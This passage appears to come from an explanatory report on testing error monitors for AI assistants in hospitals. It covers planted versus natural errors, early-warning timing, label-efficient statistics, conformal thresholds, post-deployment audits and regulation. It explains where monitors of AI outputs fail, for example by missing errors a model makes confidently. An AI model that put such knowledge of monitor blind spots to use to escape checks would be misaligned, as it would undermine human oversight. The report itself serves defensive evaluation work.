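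Planted errors are less useful for estimating recall, because they may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs, each with a correct version, a version with a bug made by a language model, and a version in which a program had changed a single operation. Over 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). False alarms on the correct versions barely changed. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out, while a model's own bug is in code written to look right.

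That is good evidence about simple planted bugs in one field, but the 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for much of the difference. The result also depends on who plants the errors and how. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, and almost every system detected more of them as the errors became more blatant. On one set of papers, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the planted numerical errors but only 22% of the planted citation errors. A vendor could get very different recall figures for the same monitor by planting different errors.

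*HalOmi* (2023) compared natural machine translation errors with errors from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that findings about detectors on the artificial errors would probably not carry over to natural ones.

Training on planted errors can still work. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on planted errors in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 errors. The best detector caught all 20. By the same calculation as before, this gives 95% confidence that recall is above about 86%, but not that it reaches 90%. The false-alarm rate was 22.1%, which would mean about 250 false alarms alongside the 20 errors caught.

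Planted errors are an especially poor test of self-error signals. If a pharmacist changes "250 mg" to "500 mg" in a model's answer, the model may assign the new number a very low probability, so a monitor that uses token probabilities could catch it easily. A wrong dose that the model generated itself may have a high probability and be harder to catch. Planted errors could also make semantic entropy look less useful than it is, because it wouldn't change when someone edits one answer.

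Planted errors are most useful for testing serious mistakes that are too rare to collect. Among 6,292 natural outputs, Li and colleagues found only 92 with an error in the calculation's goal, while 1,126 had an error in its variables. They therefore built three separate test sets: 484 correct outputs to measure false alarms, 1,266 outputs with one planted error each to check whether a detector identifies the right fault, and the natural outputs to measure performance on real mistakes. A hospital could similarly plant tenfold overdoses to check whether its monitor misses them, and report those results separately from the monitor's recall on natural errors.

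### When the alarm comes

The usual scores ignore the timing of alarms. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, November 2026) proposed PREWARN, a protocol for measuring that timing. It works for any failure that begins at an identifiable token, called the onset.

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy answers, and set the threshold on a validation sample.
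2. Run the monitor on a separate test sample with that threshold fixed.
3. Compare the time of each alarm with the onset, to see whether the monitor warned of the failure or only detected it once it had begun.

The researchers tried PREWARN on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They sampled answers from three models, ten to each of 3,630 prompts, and trained linear probes to raise an alarm before a loop began. They also tested a rule that flags an answer only when it reaches the length limit. This rule had an AUROC above 0.998 for all three models, but it never gave advance warning because it fires on the last token.

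The probes also had AUROCs above 0.99, but they differed greatly in how often they warned in time. For looping answers that raised an alarm, the table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop. The random alarms have the same false-alarm limit as the probes.

| Model | Linear probe | Random alarms | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the loop |
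| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

None of the six untrained rules, which used length, repeated text or the model's confidence, warned much more often than random alarms. AUROC was a poor guide to choosing a probe. At one layer of Apertus, a probe with adapters flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the simple probe with the best AUROC.

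The researchers kept two sources of prompts out of training. On those prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1%, but the share of loops with an early alarm fell to 20% for Llama's probe and 12% for Mistral's. Both probes still flagged almost every loop eventually, so most of the decline is visible only when timing is measured.

Nobody has yet used PREWARN to test how early a monitor warns of a factual error, as opposed to a repetition loop. De Negri and colleagues suggest using it in future for invented names and dates. The protocol would suit a probe like Obeso and colleagues' because it would show how often the probe stops the model before a wrong dose appears. But experts would have to mark where each error begins, and the annotators in Belikova and Rykov's data often disagreed about that.

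## Testing with few labels, and after deployment

A hospital whose experts have read 1,450 answers for one department is unlikely to repeat that work for every other department and every new version of the assistant. Some statistical methods need fewer expert labels, or none. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption, and the hospital has to judge whether that assumption is plausible for its own answers.

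### Estimating the error rate from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which needs no labels from the new field. It starts with labelled answers from an old field and looks for the confidence level *t* at which

share of old answers with confidence below *t* = share of old answers that are wrong

The predicted error rate in the new field is then the share of new answers with confidence below *t*. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labelled trivia answers are wrong, and the 200 least confident answers are those below 0.62, so *t* is 0.62. If 350 of 1,000 unlabelled medical answers fall below 0.62, the predicted error rate in medicine is 35%.

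The number of answers below 0.62 has to match the number of wrong answers, but they don't have to be the same answers. The method assumes that the same *t* would also match the totals in the new field. The researchers found that this often worked well for neural network classifiers, although they note that the right threshold for a new field can differ.

The method fails badly on errors that a model makes with confidence. If the assistant confidently repeats an outdated dosing rule, few of its answers fall below *t* and the predicted error rate is close to zero. The method also estimates how often the assistant is wrong, not how many of its errors the monitor catches. Applying it to the monitor's own verdicts would estimate only the monitor's accuracy, and a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate when 2% of answers are wrong.

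### Reweighting old labels

A developer may already have thousands of labelled answers from other fields. Importance weighting reuses them, and gives more weight to the old answers that are most typical of the new field:

w(x) = frequency of x in the new field / frequency of x in the old data

Here x describes an answer, for example by its length, subject and format. Developers can't count how often whole texts occur, so they usually train a classifier to tell old answers from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. This requires answers from the new field, but experts don't have to label them.

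Suppose the old data contain 800 short answers and 200 long ones, with 40 errors in each group. The monitor caught 32 of the errors in short answers and 20 of those in long ones, so its recall was 52/80, or 65%. In the new field, only 20% of answers are short. Each short answer therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each long one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated recall in the new field is

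(32 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) / (40 × 0.25 + 40 × 4) = 88 / 170 ≈ 52%

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 200 long answers. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted answers give about the same precision as 310 unweighted ones.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that answers with the same features are equally likely to be wrong, and equally likely to trigger an alarm, in the old and new fields. It also can't supply missing cases, so if the old data contain no answers about children, reweighting them won't show how the monitor performs in paediatrics.

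### Correcting machine labels with a few expert ones

A language model can label thousands of answers quickly, but its labels are biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, measures the bias on a small sample that experts have also labelled and then removes it. For an error rate, the formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(i) + (1/n) Σ [y(j) − f(j)]

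The first sum covers N answers that only the machine labelled, and the second covers n answers that experts labelled too. The label f is 1 if the machine marks an answer as wrong and 0 otherwise, and y is the expert's label for the same answer.

In this example, the machine labels 10,000 answers and experts label another 400. The margins are approximate 95% margins.

| | Errors common | Errors rare |
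|---|---|---|
| Machine marks wrong, among the 10,000 | 24% | 6.5% |
| Machine marks wrong, among the 400 | 26% | 6.5% |
| Experts mark wrong, among the 400 | 20% | 2% |
| Corrected estimate | 18% | 2% |
| Margin of the corrected estimate | ±2.8 points | ±2.3 points |
| Margin using the expert labels alone | ±3.9 points | ±1.4 points |

Where errors are common, the machine overstated the error rate in the experts' sample by six points, so the corrected estimate is 24% − 6% = 18%. The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 20%, but their sample was probably slightly worse than average, because the machine marked a larger share of answers as errors there than among the other 10,000. The margins assume that the machine marked 28 correct answers in the sample as errors and missed four actual errors. Experts alone would have to label about 700 answers to get a margin of 2.8 points.

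When errors are rare, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Here the machine marked 20 correct answers as errors and missed two of the eight real errors, so it made more mistakes than there were errors to find. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the machine's labels only partial weight. Even with the best weight, the margin of error would be only about 8% narrower than with the expert labels alone. A hospital whose assistant is usually right therefore gains little from machine labels unless the machine raises very few false alarms.

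The method works even if the machine is inaccurate, as long as the experts' sample is drawn at random from the same pool as the other answers. A sample of cardiology answers therefore can't be used to correct labels for the whole hospital. Unlike importance weighting, the method still works after the definition of an error changes, because the experts apply the current definition.

To estimate a monitor's recall, the hospital can apply the formula to the answers the monitor passed, which gives an estimate of the number of errors it missed. The machine labels have to come from a different system, because the monitor marked all of those answers as acceptable and its labels would add no information.

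*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapted the method to search results and tested it on a public benchmark and in a live product. People had labelled individual documents, but the score was for a whole query, so the standard formula didn't fit. A hospital would have the same problem if its experts labelled individual claims but it wanted to estimate the share of answers with at least one error.

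### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a hospital has the monitor's scores for 99 correct answers and will accept false alarms on 10% of correct answers. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and flags any future answer that scores above the 90th. If the next correct answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the others. Ten of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. In general, with *m* correct answers and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up.

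The hospital can use the same argument to guarantee recall. With 29 known errors, it could flag everything that scores at least as high as the third-lowest of them. The next error is equally likely to have any of the 30 possible ranks by score, and the monitor misses it only if it ranks in the lowest three, so the monitor catches it 90% of the time.

This works for any monitor, though a useless one would meet the recall target by flagging almost everything. The guarantee is an average over all cases and over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Recall could be 93% for adults and 70% for children and still average 90%. Gao's rule, which uses the highest score among the correct answers, gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold.

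*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied nine conformal methods to language models that rate summaries and reasoning. Each method gives a range of ratings meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. A wide range suggests a person should check the rating, so a hospital could use these ranges to decide which machine labels to send to its experts.

### When old and new cases differ

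The argument about equally likely positions requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A change in the mix of answers is enough to break this. Suppose that 5% of correct short answers and 20% of correct long ones score above the threshold. If the share of short answers falls from 80% to 20%, the false-alarm rate rises from about 8%, which is within the 10% limit, to about 17%, even though the rate for each kind of answer has not changed.

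If only the mix of long and short answers has changed, weights can restore the guarantee. The hospital counts each long answer four times as heavily and each short one a quarter as heavily, as in the recall example, and raises the threshold until the weighted false-alarm rate is below 10%. But the weights have to be right, and real answers differ in many more ways than length.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each prompt. The researchers tested the method on the MMLU exam and measured coverage, the share of questions for which the method's set of candidate answers includes the right one. When the calibration and test questions came from different domains, the weighted method consistently had better coverage than the standard one. This is encouraging, but exam questions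 with a few fixed options are very different from clinical notes or legal memos.

Without a correction, the false-alarm rate can be nearly twice the intended rate, as in Gao's test. Even when the false-alarm rate stays low, early alarms can become much rarer, as they did for De Negri and colleagues' probes.

Weights can't help when the definition of "error" changes. Suppose a new guideline halves the maximum dose of a drug. Answers that recommend the old dose look the same as before, so their weights don't change. The calibration data still list them as correct, so the hospital would choose a threshold meant to let them through. Someone has to relabel the affected answers under the new guideline before any of these calculations are valid.

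### Running the monitor silently

Before sending alarms to staff, a hospital can run the monitor on live requests and record its scores without acting on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raises a similar idea in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that "shadow deployment" means running a device in a live workflow without affecting patient care.

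A monitor's silent period shows, without any labels, how many alarms a day staff would receive. It also supplies real local answers for the experts to label. But it can't show whether staff will read the alarms. The hospital should decide in advance what to do if the silent monitor flags a tenfold overdose. For example, a pharmacist who isn't involved in the test could check the most serious flags the same day.

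### Audits of unflagged answers

Once the monitor is live, only a regular audit of the answers it passed can show whether its recall has fallen. The audit can sample answers that scored just below the threshold more heavily, since most missed errors should be there, but it should also sample the rest. Suppose the monitor passed 8,880 answers. Experts read 220 of the 880 highest-scoring ones (one in four) and 80 of the other 8,000 (one in 100). To estimate the total number of missed errors, they count each error found in the high-scoring group as four and each error found in the low-scoring group as 100.

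If the experts find eight errors in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group, the estimate is 32 missed errors. But finding none in 80 low-scoring answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7%, so that group could still contain almost 300 errors. A plain random sample of 300 would include about 270 low-scoring answers, and finding no errors among those would lower the upper limit to about 90. A generic monitor is likely to give low scores to errors the assistant makes confidently, so an audit should include plenty of low-scoring answers.

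### Corrections from users

Corrections from staff cost the hospital almost nothing and can reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor way to measure recall. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One participant warned that users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The report also cites research finding that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or they don't know that they can.

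Staff also see the alarms, which biases their corrections just as it would bias expert labels. Suppose the assistant makes 100 errors and the monitor flags 70 of them. If staff correct 80% of the flagged errors and 10% of the others, the hospital receives 56 corrections of flagged answers and three of unflagged ones. The monitor then appears to have caught 56 of 59 errors, or 95%, although its true recall is 70%. Retraining the monitor on those corrections would mostly teach it to find errors it already finds.

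### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the requests, the answers or the standard of correctness after launch. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI-enabled devices, the FDA lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure among the causes. A hospital can track some changes without labels, such as changes in the length and subject of requests, the distribution of the monitor's scores and the share of answers the monitor flags.

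The share of flagged answers is a weak indicator of the error rate. A monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 11.2% of claims when 2% are wrong, and 12.4% when 4% are wrong. At 1,000 claims a day, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about a percentage point, so the hospital could need weeks to notice that the assistant's error rate had doubled. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12% would have a bigger effect, taking the share from 11.2% to 13.2%. When alarms increase, staff therefore have to read a sample of them to find out whether the assistant or the monitor has got worse.

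A change in a guideline may not affect the scores. To catch that kind of drift, the hospital needs to test at regular intervals and also whenever a relevant guideline changes or a new department starts using the assistant. Rao and colleagues list when to run such tests as an open question, and participants asked whether the timing should depend on events, elapsed time or both.

### When the underlying model changes

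A monitor built for one model may not work as well on its replacement. A linear probe is trained on one model's hidden states, so a new model needs a new probe. Token probabilities and semantic entropy are still available, but the old thresholds may be wrong. A check against patient records needs the least adjustment, although the new model may make kinds of error that the check was never tested on.

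The hospital can reuse its test questions and reference answers, but not its experts' verdicts, because those apply to the old model's answers. Experts need to judge a new sample of the new model's answers, preferably collected before the switch, while the new model and the monitor both run without showing their output to users. Prediction-powered inference could give a more precise estimate from that sample if the new model's errors are common enough.

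A supplier may also update a model without telling its customers. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, suggested one precaution to the FDA in 2024 and describes it in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The software maker repeats a fixed performance test every night and looks for unexpected changes. Since a language model's answers vary anyway, the maker must first measure how much the results differ from night to night when nothing has changed. A larger difference would show that the monitor needs retesting, but not how well it handles the new model's errors.

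### What official bodies ask for

NIST's report lists the difficulties that participants and 87 papers described, including a shortage of reliable labels to compare outputs with and a lack of agreed standards for monitoring. It sets no requirements. One participant asked whether third-party monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them. Another complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

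In its discussion paper, which is also not guidance, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The options for monitoring are repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes to another company's model. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers, and thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to let later data make up for uncertainty at the time of approval.

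The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a device maker agree certain future changes with the agency in advance, instead of making a new submission for each one. The FDA documents apply only to medical devices, and the discussion paper leaves open which uses of generative AI count as devices, so a hospital's general assistant may not be covered.

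Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and legal research for judges, but not legal research for law firms.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed much of the regime. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for systems on that list now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI used as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws, the European Parliament gives a date of August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. The monitoring duty, Article 72, is in a different chapter, but it will presumably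 have little effect before the new dates, because the postponed sections determine which systems are high-risk and what standards they must meet.

None of the three bodies requires evidence about the error monitor itself, such as its recall in the field where it is used, though the FDA comes closest. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks in its discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. It also proposes that experts who grade a device's test answers be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer, even when the "expert" is a language model. That independence would not show that the grader is accurate. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit such a grader, and that it pass only if they accept more than 95% of its verdicts.

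The FDA paper proposes testing the finished device as users receive it, so a built-in monitor would count towards the overall result without being scored separately. That result could hide whether a low error rate comes from the assistant or from its monitor. Suppose one assistant is wrong 3% of the time and has a monitor that blocks none of its errors, while another is wrong 10% of the time and has a monitor that blocks 70% of them. In both cases, about three wrong answers per 100 requests reach the user. If the second monitor blocks only 20% of errors in a new department, that number rises to eight, even though the assistant makes no more errors than before.
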